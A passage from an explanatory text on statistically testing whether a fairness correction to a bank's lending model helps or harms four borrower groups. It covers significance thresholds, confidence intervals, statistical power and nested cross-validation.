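| C | 5 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 0 | 2 | −4 to +11 points |
| D | 15 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 10 | 1 | −30 to −5 points |

The correction clearly helped group D. If it had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten fixed errors and one new one would occur only 1.2% of the time, which is just under the 1.25% Bonferroni threshold for four groups. The size of the benefit is much less certain, with an interval of 5 to 30 points. The Wilson interval for the group's remaining error is 6% to 24%, so the bank can't tell whether group D is now served as well as the others.

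The test can't show that the correction is harmless. Group C's two new errors could easily be chance, but the group's true error could also have risen by 11 points. Groups A and B also fail the bank's 5-point rule, because their intervals extend above 5 points. If the correction did no net harm and changed the same share of predictions, about 100 test labels per group would typically bring the upper limit below 5 points.

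Small harms are very hard to detect with 50 labels per group. Suppose the correction creates errors for 5% of a group and fixes none. An exact test at the 5% level needs at least six new errors to detect the harm, and the chance of seeing that many is about 4%. The bank also can't measure particular kinds of error precisely. If a fifth of each group defaulted, each group's test set has only ten people for measuring the false positive rate.

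The bank should also compare how much the correction reduces error on the two parts of its data. Suppose it reduced overall error by 7 points on the 400 fitting labels and by 4 points on the 200 test labels. Overfitting would produce a smaller gain on new people, although a 3-point difference could also be chance. If the test set showed no gain, the bank should discard the correction.

Nested cross-validation would make fuller use of the labels. The bank would divide the 600 borrowers into five parts, hold out 120 at a time, and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, on the other 480. Every borrower would be tested once, giving 150 test cases per group. If group C showed the same pattern, with six new errors and none fixed, its interval would be about 0 to +8 points, and the bank would have good reason to suspect harm.

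But this tests five slightly different corrections instead of the one the bank will use, and their fitting data overlap, so the intervals may be too narrow. With either design, if the bank adjusts the correction in response to the result for group C, the labels it tested on become part of the audit set, and it needs new labels to test the revised correction.
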